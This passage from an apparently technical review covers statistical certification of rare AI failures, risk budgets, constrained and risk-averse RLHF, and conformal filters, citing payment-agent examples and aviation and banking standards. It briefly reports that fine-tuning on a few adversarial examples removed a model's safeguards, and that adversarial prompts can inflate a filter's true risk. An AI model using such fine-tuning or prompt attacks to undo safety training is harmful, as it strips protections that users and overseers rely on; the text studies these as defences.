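The after-the-fact bound is valid in the original example because anyone could rebuild the final agent from the 30 repaired invoices. With k = 30, N = 3,000 and δ = 5%, the sharper version bounds the failure probability at 1.6%. Pick-to-Learn runs this kind of repair loop by a fixed rule. Engineers who make repairs by hand could not normally show that the other 2,970 invoices did not influence their repairs.

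Using new invoices for every version removes this error, but a version that should fail can still pass by chance, and testing more versions makes this more likely. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% and the repairs never improve it. Each version then has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 new cases, so the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 64%. The team can correct for this by allowing the first version a certificate error of δ/2, the second δ/4, and so on, so that the total stays below δ. At δ = 5%, the first version then needs 3.7/α clean cases and the tenth needs 9.9/α.

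### Tests that can stop at any time

The same error can arise within a single test. Suppose a tester plans 3.0/α trials, extends the test to 4.7/α after one failure and to 6.3/α after two, and keeps extending it until the Clopper–Pearson bound falls to α. Each look has a 5% error rate on its own, but if the true failure rate is exactly α, the tester has about a 12% chance of certifying the system by the fifth look.

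*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that p-values and confidence intervals for a fixed sample size lose their guarantees if the tester uses the data to decide when to stop. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) states that a tester who checks the p-value continuously is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) finds the same flaw in AI systems that write one candidate program after another and release the first whose test scores look significant.

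*Anytime-valid* tests allow the tester to look after every trial. One way to construct them is as a bet against the hypothesis that the failure rate is α or higher. The tester starts with €1 and chooses a rate r below α. Each clean trial multiplies the money by (1 − r)/(1 − α), and each failure multiplies it by r/α. If the true rate is α, the average multiplier is

α × r/α + (1 − α) × (1 − r)/(1 − α) = r + (1 − r) = 1,

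and if the true rate is higher, the average is below 1. The bet therefore can't make money on average if the hypothesis is true. *Ville's inequality* then says that the money ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. With δ = 5%, the tester can stop and certify the system as soon as the €1 has become €20. Statisticians call such a running total an *e-process*.

If r is zero, the money reaches €20 after 3.0/α failure-free trials, as in the rule of three, but a single failure loses all the money. A positive r allows the test to continue after failures. The table shows how many millions of trials are needed to certify a failure probability of one in a million at δ = 5%.

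| Failures so far | Sample size fixed in advance | Anytime-valid, r = α/10 | Anytime-valid, r = α/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 16.1 | 12.9 |

A tester who expects a very reliable system needs about 11% more trials to be able to stop at any time. The choice of method matters more when the tolerated failure rate is small. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) samples a model's answers to one prompt and stops once an anytime-valid bound settles whether the violation probability is within the tolerated rate. The margin in that bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so certifying a rate of 1% takes about 32,000 answers without a violation, compared with about 330 for the bet with r = α/10.

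Reusing cases is still unsafe in anytime-valid testing, because the tester has to place each bet before seeing the result. The tester also cannot carry winnings over from one version of a system to a repaired version. If the money reached €20 across several versions, that would show only that at least one of them had a failure rate below α, and that version might not be the current one.

Zhou and colleagues also let the auditor use earlier results to choose which kind of input to test next. They test whether any sizeable group of inputs has a success rate below a threshold, sometimes reaching a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. A failed audit shows that such a group exists, but passing doesn't rule one out unless the auditor's strategy is strong enough to find any that exists. Such small samples are enough only when failures are common. At a tolerated rate of one in a million, each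 clean trial increases the tester's money by at most about one part in a million.

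## From one decision to millions

Even a certified failure rate of one in a million is too high for the payment agent. It approves 10,000 payments a day, or 3.65 million a year, so the company should expect 3.65 severe failures a year at that rate. If each payment fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n payments is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which here comes to 97%. To keep it below 1% a year, p can be at most about 2.8 × 10⁻⁹.

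By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1.09 billion trials without a failure, or nearly 300 years of payments. Higher volume does not shorten this time, because a company with ten times as many payments collects evidence ten times as fast but needs a failure rate ten times lower to keep its yearly risk below 1%.

The expected number of failures, n × p, is close to the chance of at least one failure when it is small, but not when it is near 1. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The model produces one harmful output a day on average, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, because some days have several and others have none.

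### Dividing a risk budget

An upper limit on the chance of any failure does not need independence. The *union bound*, or Boole's inequality, which also justified splitting a joint chance constraint into equal shares, holds for any events:

P(A₁ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ).

The left-hand side counts each outcome with any failure once, while the sum counts it once per failure. For the payment agent, the bound requires a failure rate of 1% divided by 3.65 million, or 2.74 × 10⁻⁹ per decision. Assuming independence relaxes this only to 2.75 × 10⁻⁹.

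In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) work out how much the bound can overstate the risk. The bound is exact when no two failures can happen together. If N equally likely failures always coincide, the true probability of failure is 1/N of the sum of their probabilities. They argue that most practical planning problems are closer to the exact case, since a vehicle, for example, cannot hit two separate obstacles at once.

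Their planner divides the total tolerated failure rate among the constraints at each time step, which they call *risk allocation*. Equal shares are the simplest choice, but *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) calls them generally conservative. Ono and colleagues explain why with the example of a racing car that must finish as fast as possible with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver takes most of the risk at the corner.

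Suppose the car drives along a straight, through a corner and along another straight. Its position error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm at each step. Every centimetre of safety margin adds 1 millisecond to the car's time on a straight and 10 milliseconds at the corner.

| | First straight | Corner | Second straight | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares: risk | 0.033% | 0.033% | 0.033% | |
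| Equal shares: margin | 34.0 cm | 34.0 cm | 34.0 cm | 408 ms |
| Optimised shares: risk | 0.007% | 0.086% | 0.007% | |
| Optimised shares: margin | 38.0 cm | 31.4 cm | 38.0 cm | 390 ms |

At the optimum, shifting a little risk from one step to another no longer saves time. The optimal split saves less than 5%, because the margin under a normal distribution changes slowly with the tolerated rate. Even if the corner received the whole budget, its margin would only shrink to 30.9 cm. But the gap between that margin and the one for an equal share widens as steps are added. With 1,000 steps, an equal share is one in a million and requires 47.5 cm. If the errors had a power-law tail with k = 3, dividing the budget by 1,000 would multiply the margin by about ten.

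An *iterative* method starts from fixed shares, solves for the best plan, adjusts the shares to suit that plan and repeats. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) tests this on a control problem with a total risk budget of 3%. Equal shares left the true failure probability far below 3%, while the iterative method brought it very close to 3%. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) adjusts the shares while the system is running. A company could apply this to payments by giving most of its risk budget to the kinds of payment that are most expensive to check.

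### When many decisions fail together

The union bound limits the chance of any failure, but not how many failures happen at once. Under policy B, each payment has a 0.05% chance of losing €100,000, and these errors could arise in two ways. Payments could fail independently. Alternatively, an unusual input, such as a new invoice format, could reach every copy of the agent on one day in 2,000, so that all 10,000 payments fail on that day and none fail on other days.

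| | Independent errors | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given payment fails | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Expected failures per day | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of any failure on a given day | 99.3% | 0.05% |
| Chance of 20 or more failures on a given day | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Average loss over the worst 1% of days | €1.2 million | €50 million |

Each payment has the same loss distribution in both cases, so its violation probability, VaR and CVaR are also the same. The two cases differ only when the company measures its loss over a whole day. If losing €2 million in a day would bankrupt the company, independent errors would bankrupt it about once in 8,000 years, while the shared trigger has a 17% chance of doing so within a year. Yet the shared trigger would more easily meet a limit on the chance of any failure in a day, because most days would have none.

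Language models make some errors that depend on particular inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) tested three small models on school mathematics problems, with about 100,000 variants of each problem. On one problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction in the problem was 2/7. Taking a majority vote over many runs on each variant removed random slips, so the remaining errors were even more concentrated on a few inputs. The percentages may not hold for stronger models, and the study reports only problems on which a model failed often enough to measure.

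Aircraft engineers check for shared causes because their calculations often assume that failures are independent. Suppose two control channels each fail with probability 3 × 10⁻⁵ in an hour. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour with probability 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. If 1% of one channel's failures also disable the other, the probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, more than 300 times as high. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) calls for manufacturers to do a *common mode analysis*, a search for errors in specification, design, manufacturing or maintenance that could invalidate the independence assumption.

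Knight Capital, a US trading firm, shows how quickly a shared fault can spread. According to a 2013 US Securities and Exchange Commission order, the firm had installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers. On 1 August 2012, a reused setting activated an obsolete function on the eighth. While processing 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. During the incident, staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, which activated the old function there too.

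The loss averaged about $115 per trade, so an average trade would not have counted as a failure under a €500 threshold. A hard cap on the total value of orders per minute would have limited the damage whatever the cause.

### Where tolerated rates come from

The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours comes from dividing a risk budget equally. The FAA traces it to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them. They concluded that severe accidents from this cause should happen less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

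The limit therefore applies to each failure condition separately. An aircraft with 100 such conditions, all at the limit, could have a catastrophic failure every 10 million hours on average. The FAA says its values are not accident-rate goals. It sets looser limits for less severe outcomes, about 10⁻⁷ per hour for hazardous conditions, which may kill a small number of people, and 10⁻⁵ for major ones, which may injure some. Together, these limits amount to several chance constraints with different severity thresholds.

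With narrow exceptions, the FAA does not allow any single failure to lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts controls on the development process, which become stricter as the possible harm grows. An agent that could cause a catastrophe with one wrong output would be hard to approve under these rules, even with an excellent test record.

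The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, decided in 2013 to replace VaR at 99% with expected shortfall, its name for CVaR, at 97.5%. It said VaR did not capture tail risk and had given banks an incentive to take on more of it. The Basel Committee (2016) then adopted the change.

Expected shortfall at 97.5% was meant to capture about as much risk as VaR at 99%. For normally distributed losses it does, with expected shortfall 2.34 standard deviations above the mean and VaR 2.33. For Student t losses with 3 degrees of freedom, expected shortfall is 11% higher than VaR. The difference is larger for payment policy B, which scores zero on VaR and €2,000 on expected shortfall. Policy A scores €1,000 on both measures.

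The current rules, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, also require banks to calibrate expected shortfall to the 12 months in which their portfolio would have lost the most, searching back to at least 2007. Regulators then multiply the modelled requirement by at least 1.5, and by more if a bank's daily losses exceed its 99% VaR too often, so VaR still serves as a check on the models.

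Rules for automated driving rely less on numbers. UN News (2026) reports that new UN rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human and to pose no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft global regulation, notes that the draft prescribes no single performance metric. Manufacturers must instead present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on this argument, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict pass/fail criteria.

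One of the drafts, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. Countries have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026). The EU's existing rules (EUR-Lex) similarly require the manufacturer to affirm that its system is "free from unreasonable risks".

Developers of the most capable AI models have said more about severity than about probability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but states no tolerated rate for such harm. In both this framework and Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, the required safeguards depend on the model's capabilities. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers are expected to estimate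 the probability and severity of harm and set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The code allows qualitative estimates and prescribes no numerical rate.

### Should the target be a number?

A total budget can be divided among components or companies only if it is a number. A numerical target also lets a regulator set the standard before seeing the results and outsiders check later whether a system met it. A manufacturer and a regulator can disagree about whether the same accident record shows an "unreasonable" risk, but they would have less to argue about if they had agreed on a rate, a unit and a way of counting.

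But a precise probability can make people seem to know more than they do. Banks must hold capital against defaults up to the 99.9% quantile of yearly losses, and the Basel Committee acknowledges that standard backtesting cannot directly validate a model at that level. By the rule of three, validating it with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independent years without a breach. Regulators instead rely on stress tests and similar indirect checks. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of errors by crews or maintenance workers. Language model errors are probably more like these human errors than like the failure of worn-out valves, because they depend on the situations the models encounter.

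Choosing the tolerated rate α also involves a value judgement. Suppose the company could halve its yearly chance of a severe failure from 1% to 0.5% by spending €1 million a year. If it declines, it implicitly values avoiding one such failure at less than €200 million. Customers who would bear part of the loss might choose a different figure, but they cannot tell from a contract that states only "α = 1%" that the company had a choice.

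It also matters whether the limit applies to each payment or to the whole year. If the company keeps its limit of 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ per payment but grows to 365 million payments a year, the yearly chance of a severe failure can rise from 1% to about 63%. Limiting the total risk per year avoids this, but requires a stricter limit per payment as the business grows.

Basing the target on past accidents still requires judgement, because someone must choose which accidents to count. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to this part of the draft EU rules, warning that setting the criteria for automated valet parking from decades-old national data covering many kinds of vehicle could make safety worse. A standard of "no unreasonable risk" involves the same choice of baseline, but leaves it to the people who write and approve each safety case. That is a good reason to publish a number and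 its derivation, even where the evidence is too weak to base approval on the number alone.

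## Tail constraints in the training of learned models

Developers can also impose a tolerated rate during training. A learned model's decision rule, or *policy*, depends on numerical parameters θ, which training adjusts in many small steps to raise a score. The goal of constrained training is the best score among policies that keep some other quantity, usually a cost, within a limit.

### Constrained decision processes and multipliers

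The standard framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*, for which Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book. It consists of states, actions and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Each action earns a reward and incurs a cost, and the policy must solve

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d.

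For a language model, the prompt is usually the state and the whole answer is a single action.

A *Lagrange multiplier* λ ≥ 0 turns the limit into a price per unit of cost:

max over θ, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[reward] − λ(E[cost] − d).

Training improves the policy at the current λ, then raises λ if the average cost is above d and lowers it if the cost is below. Suppose a model can give a bold answer with reward 10 and cost 3, or a cautious one with reward 6 and cost 1, and the limit d is 2. At λ = 2, reward minus λ times cost is 4 for both answers. When λ is lower, the model always gives the bold answer and exceeds the limit, so λ rises. When λ is higher, it always gives the cautious answer, so λ falls. The best policy within the limit gives each answer half the time, so its average cost is exactly 2 even though half of its answers have a cost of 3.

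In 2018 Chow, Ghavamzadeh and co-authors replaced the limit on average cost with a percentile criterion, either a chance constraint on the total cost or a limit on its CVaR. For the CVaR limit, their algorithms jointly adjust the policy, the multiplier and the reserve t from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. They proved that the algorithms converge to locally optimal policies.

### Training from human feedback

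In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model is then trained to produce answers with high predicted reward without moving too far from its starting point. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness and trains a *cost model* on the harmfulness judgements. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) formulates this method as the constrained problem above, with the same multiplier. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats this limit on average cost as the standard formulation.

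Harmless answers can have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. If 99% of answers have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of 99, the average is zero and the model meets a limit of zero on average cost.

Even the average may exceed its limit on new prompts, because training estimates it from a sample. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) therefore reserve some prompts for testing. They train on the rest under a stricter constraint, which limits the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. They then use the reserved prompts to compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost, and return the model only if this bound is within the limit. The probability of returning a model that breaks the limit is at most δ if future prompts come from the same distribution and the sample average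 is normally distributed.

In 30 training runs with δ = 10%, no model broke the limit. This puts the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just enough to support the claimed 10% bound. At the two strictest limits tested, Safe RLHF's model exceeded the limit and the paper's model did not, in one run each.

The guarantee covers only average cost, and its normality assumption is least reliable when costs are rare and severe. Under payment policy B, 61% of 1,000-payment samples include no loss, so their average and standard deviation are zero. The bound is then zero too, and a test with a nominal error of 5% would be wrong at least 61% of the time. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, which requires a maximum cost instead of normality. With a maximum of €100,000 and δ = 5%, it gives a bound of about €3,900 for a 1,000-payment sample with no losses.

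*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) maximises the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes, so CVaR is the objective and there is no fixed limit to meet. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model for a range of α, and the user picks the level when running it. In a harmlessness test at a size of 70 million parameters, this model's average score over the worst 20% of answers was 8.54. A model trained only for α = 20% scored 8.58, one trained at α = 90% scored 5.57, and the original model scored −2.83.

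These tests covered tails of 20% to 80%, far above the rates that matter for severe failures. At α = 1%, a batch of 100 answers contains on average only one from the tail, so each batch provides little data for training on the tail.

Liu and colleagues compute CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts, so the CVaR in their objective also doesn't capture variation in loss between prompts. If policy B's errors all come from one invoice in 2,000, CVaR at α = 1% is €100,000 for that invoice and zero for the others. The average is then €50, the same as the ordinary mean loss. If the errors are spread evenly over all invoices, the average is €5,000, the same as CVaR over all payments.

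*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the trained model's whole distribution of costs with a reference model's. Ideally, every quantile would be at or below the reference's, a condition called *first-order stochastic dominance*. In practice, the method requires the weighted improvements across all quantiles to add up to at least κ, counting quantiles that get worse as zero. When all the weight is on the highest costs, meeting this requirement guarantees that CVaR falls by at least κ only if no quantile in the tail gets worse. With equal weights and κ = 10, a model that lowers costs by 12 at 99% of quantiles passes, however much costs rise in the worst 1%.

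The cost model used in training rated 97% of the CVaR-weighted model's answers as safe, against 93% for Safe RLHF. A separate judge compared the two models' answers to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. It rated the CVaR-weighted model less harmful in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF less harmful in 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs.

### A limit on the share of examples that get worse

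Fine-tuning a model on new data can undo its earlier safety training. Entesari and Fazlyab cite a study in which ten adversarial examples were enough to remove GPT-3.5's safeguards. To limit the damage, they impose a chance constraint on a fixed set of prompts, each paired with a safe answer. The loss on example i is the fall in the log-probability of its safe answer, compared with a reference model θ₀:

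Δᵢ(θ) = ln P_θ₀(answer i | prompt i) − ln P_θ(answer i | prompt i).

The share of examples with Δᵢ > τ must be at most α. In the main experiments, τ is 0.1 and α is 5%, so the probability of the safe answer may fall by more than about 9.5% on at most one example in 20.

Training by gradients can't use this share directly, because it stays constant under small changes in θ and then jumps. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the indicator with a ramp, one of the generating functions used earlier to approximate chance constraints:

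average of max(1 + β(Δᵢ − τ), 0) ≤ α, with β = 10.

As before, any model that meets this stricter condition also meets the chance constraint on those examples. Unlike in the earlier problems, the condition isn't convex in θ.

It also limits CVaR. Set t = τ − 1/β. Then 1 + β(Δᵢ − τ) equals β(Δᵢ − t), and dividing the condition by αβ gives

E[(Δ − t)₊]/α ≤ 1/β,

where E is the average over the examples. Adding t to both sides gives t + E[(Δ − t)₊]/α ≤ τ. CVaR is the minimum of the left-hand side over all t, so CVaR_α(Δ) ≤ τ. The average deterioration over the worst 5% of examples is therefore at most 0.1.

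With these settings t is zero, and the condition reduces to E[Δ₊] ≤ 0.005. This still limits an average, though Entesari and Fazlyab present their method as an alternative to controlling average risk. Unlike a limit on the average change, it does not let improvements on some examples offset deterioration on others. But if 4,999 of their 5,000 examples stay the same, the remaining one can lose 25 units of log-probability, which makes its safe answer about 70 billion times less likely.

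### Correcting the gradient

Write g(θ) for the ramp average minus α, so that the limit is g ≤ 0, and v for the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning would move the parameters. The method picks the direction u closest to v that satisfies

∇g · u ≤ −κg,

where κ > 0 controls how quickly the model may approach the limit. If v satisfies this, training proceeds as usual. Otherwise the solution is

u = v − λ∇g, with λ = (∇g · v + κg)/‖∇g‖².

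In a two-parameter example, let v = (3, 2), ∇g = (0, 1) and κ = 1. If the model is at its limit, λ is 2 and u is (3, 0), so training keeps the part of the step that doesn't affect safety. With slack of 0.5, u is (3, 0.5). With a violation of 0.5, u is (3, −0.5), which moves the model back towards the limit.

Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to the inverse of the learning rate. To a first approximation, a step can then use up all the slack in the constraint but not violate it, and must completely remove any existing violation. A conventional multiplier reacts only after a violation. In a comparison on mathematics problems, the model gave harmful answers to 30.3% of test prompts with the closed-form correction and 38.0% with a multiplier. The correction roughly doubles the time per training step.

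### What the experiments found

The experiments used three models and three tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Entesari and Fazlyab first trained each model on 5,000 safe answers to produce the aligned reference. They then trained it on 1,000 examples, half from the task and half consisting of harmful prompts and answers. The constraint used the same 5,000 safe answers from the first stage. They used a classifier to evaluate the models' answers to 700 held-out harmful prompts.

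The table gives the percentage of those prompts that drew harmful answers in the sentiment experiment.

| Model | Original | Aligned reference | Fine-tuned, no defence | Fine-tuned with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0 | 35.0 | 54.6 | 34.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4 | 54.6 | 67.0 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3 | 78.6 | 91.0 | 77.6 |

The constraint kept each model close to its reference and reduced accuracy only slightly on this task. Qwen-3.5-4B reached 95.7% with the constraint, compared with 97.3% without a defence. The reduction was much larger in mathematics, where accuracy was 26.7% with the constraint and 63.3% without it. The aligned reference solved 17.0% of the problems, so the constrained model still improved with training.

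For two of the three models, the aligned reference gave more harmful answers than the original model. A constraint on deterioration preserves whatever level of safety the reference has.

### Why a 5% limit allows 34% harmful answers

The 5% limit applies to examples that get worse, and the reference model already gave harmful answers to 35% of prompts. Even if at most 5% of prompts could change from a safe answer to a harmful one, up to 40% could still get harmful answers.

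The limit doesn't guarantee even that, because it concerns the 5,000 training examples, not the held-out prompts. It also applies only to the likelihood of one particular safe answer. Even a safe model gives a specific 100-word answer a tiny probability, because it could refuse in many other ways. Fine-tuning can leave that probability unchanged while moving probability from other refusals to harmful answers.

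Sampling noise weakens the constraint further. Each training step estimates g and its gradient from only ten safety examples. If exactly 5% of the examples exceed the threshold, about 60% of batches of ten contain none of them. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that their guarantee needs exact values and suggest tightening the limit by a small buffer.

The tolerated rate, α, was only loosely linked to harm. When α rose from 1% to 20% in the sentiment experiment, the share of harmful answers stayed between 30% and 32%. Another test used as its reference a version of Qwen-3.5-4B that a different alignment method had made safer. Fine-tuning this version under the constraint raised its share of harmful answers from 20.4% to 37.8%. Entesari and Fazlyab conclude that token likelihood doesn't fully capture the extra safety, and add that τ may have been too loose for this reference. They propose applying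 the constraint to a reward model's scores of the answers the fine-tuned model generates. That would measure something closer to harm, but the limit would then depend on the reward model's errors.

### An optimiser placed after the model

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, put the chance constraint in a separate component that selects the final action. It can follow any model, and it works in four steps:

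1. The model proposes candidate actions, such as 16 answers to a prompt.
2. A safety classifier labels each candidate.
3. The system estimates how likely a candidate with that label is to be unsafe, from the classifier's record on cases with known outcomes and a prior probability that the user supplies.
4. An optimiser picks the best candidate whose estimated risk is within the user's tolerated rate, or a default action if there is none.

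Suppose the user believes that 10% of candidates are harmful, and the classifier labels 0.1% of harmful candidates and 80% of harmless ones "safe". By Bayes' rule, a candidate with that label is harmful with probability

(0.1 × 0.001)/(0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.014%,

which is well within a tolerated rate of 0.1%. If an attacker's prompts make 90% of candidates harmful, the probability is 1.1%, about 80 times as high. The system would still report 0.014%, because the prior comes from the user.

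The known cases also help train the classifier, which would make it look more accurate than it is. Kim and colleagues compensate by counting a case as correct only if the label would stay the same under any change in the classifier's scores up to a margin ξ. They prove that the resulting risk estimate is never too low if the prior is right, the set of possible safety labels is finite, the known cases cover the real distribution closely, the classifier gives similar inputs similar scores, and a safe default action exists.

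Covering the distribution becomes harder as inputs become more complex. Their theorem gives an upper bound on the number of cases needed to keep both kinds of classification error below e. This bound is proportional to e^(−2n), where n is the number of input dimensions, so halving e multiplies it by four in one dimension and by about a million in ten. For a language model, whose inputs have far more dimensions, the bound is too large to be useful.

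The most impressive results come from SafetyGym, a simulated environment where an agent must reach goals without entering hazardous areas. With the framework, the agent had three collisions in 10 million actions, against 1,000 to 3,000 with a Lagrangian method that earned similar rewards. The simulator supplied 10 million cases with exact labels for the classifier. Three collisions would put the rate below 0.8 per million actions with 95% confidence only if the actions were independent, and consecutive actions in one run are not.

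The language test used a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a refusal as the default action. The share of unsafe answers stayed below the limits the user set. A cost model from the Safe RLHF work labelled the known cases and also judged the final answers, so the test measured agreement with that model. The timing analysis describes an evaluation on 800 prompts. Even if none of them had produced an unsafe answer, an evaluation of that size could not establish a rate below 0.37% with 95% confidence. The framework did better than a simple filter that discards any answer its classifier flags, and about as well as another filter that used a fully fine-tuned classifier.

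Kim and colleagues also say that the ξ in their experiments may be smaller than the proof requires. If so, the low failure rates are experimental findings about these systems, and the theorem does not guarantee them.

The claim that the framework is independent of domain holds for its optimiser, which Kim and colleagues also applied to production planning without changing its basic form. The inputs, however, depend on the domain. To use the framework for payments, a company would need invoices with known outcomes, an estimate of how common fraud is, and a default action. Holding a suspicious payment is a safe default only if paying late does no serious harm.

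## Calibrated filters and abstention at the time of use

Kim and colleagues' framework fails if the user misjudges how many candidates are harmful. *Conformal risk control* doesn't need that estimate. It uses past cases with known outcomes to set a cutoff on a risk score for a finished model's outputs. A filter releases the outputs that score below the cutoff and abstains on the rest, for example by passing them to a person. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) derived the method from conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

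### A threshold from 19 past payments

Suppose that every payment gets a risk score between 0 and 1, and that the filter releases a payment if its score is below a threshold λ. The loss is 1 if the filter releases a wrong payment and 0 otherwise, so a held payment costs nothing. Raising λ can add losses but never remove them. Write L₁(λ), …, L_N(λ) for the losses of N past cases and B for the largest possible loss. The rule picks the highest λ for which

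(B + L₁(λ) + … + L_N(λ))/(N + 1) ≤ α.

The B stands in for the next case, whose loss nobody knows yet.

Suppose the company has 19 past payments checked by its accounts department, and α is 10%. Three of the payments were wrong, with scores of 0.35, 0.62 and 0.80. With B = 1, the filter may release one of these three, because (1 + 1)/20 is 10%. The threshold is therefore 0.62, which releases the wrong payment at 0.35 and holds the other two. At α = 5% the filter may release none of the three, so the threshold falls to 0.35. At α = 1% the filter must hold every payment, because B alone contributes 1/20, or 5%. The company would need at least 99 checked payments before the filter could release any at this level.

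Adding the next payment to the 19 shows why the rule works. Someone who knew all 20 outcomes could choose the highest threshold that releases at most two wrong payments. The rule's threshold is never higher than that, because the rule counted the twentieth payment as wrong in advance. If the 20 payments are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have come last, so at the threshold chosen with all 20 outcomes known, the last payment is a wrong release with probability at most 2/20. Lowering the threshold to the rule's can't increase this probability.

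The same argument covers any bounded loss that never falls as the threshold rises, such as the share of a tumour that a scan-reading model misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that the gap between the expected loss and α shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so the rule is only slightly stricter than necessary when N is large.

The limit applies to wrong releases as a share of all payments, including those the filter holds. A filter that holds 90% of payments can be wrong about every payment it releases and still meet a 10% limit.

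### One calibration set or the average over all of them

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the expected loss in this guarantee is an average over both the calibration data and the next case. A company has only one calibration set, so its filter can be worse than average. If more than 10% of payments are wrong to begin with and no two scores are equal, about 42% of calibration sets of 19 payments produce a filter whose true rate exceeds 10%. With 999 payments, the true rate usually lies between 8% and 12% but still exceeds 10% almost half the time.

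Under a high-probability guarantee, the filter in use has a true rate of at most α, except with probability δ, the certificate error. The company can get this guarantee by computing the Clopper–Pearson bound at each threshold, starting with the strictest, and stopping before the first threshold whose bound exceeds α. At α = 10% and δ = 5%, this takes at least 29 past payments, whereas the average guarantee takes nine. At α = one in a million and the same δ, the high-probability guarantee takes about three million and the average guarantee 999,999. A company that calibrates once and then runs the filter for a year should use the high-probability guarantee, because the average guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, and the company will use just one.

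### Filters that limit the tail

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the CVaR of the toxicity ratings people would give a model's answers within a ceiling, with certificate error δ. People can't rate every answer at the time of use, so the filter relies on a classifier's score. For each calibration prompt, the language model writes several answers and people rate them all. The loss at threshold λ is the worst human rating among the answers that the classifier scores below λ. If no answer scores below λ, the system declines to answer and the loss is zero. The method picks the highest λ for which an upper confidence bound on CVaR stays within the ceiling at λ and at every lower threshold.

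The guarantee holds even if the classifier disagrees with people, because the calibration uses the human ratings. A poor classifier makes the model write more answers before one passes. The main assumption is that calibration prompts and future prompts are independent draws from the same population.

The experiment used Llama 2 7B and 10,000 prompts, 60% of them for calibration. Chen and colleagues set ceilings on CVaR of 0.15 to 0.35, on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of prompts, with δ = 5%. All three confidence bounds they compared kept CVaR within the ceiling on the remaining prompts. The bound that came closest to the ceiling, and needed the fewest answers per prompt, relies on a normal approximation that is valid only for large samples. The experiment used a toxicity classifier, Detoxify, in place of the human raters, and a copy of Detoxify retrained on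 skewed data supplied the filter's scores.

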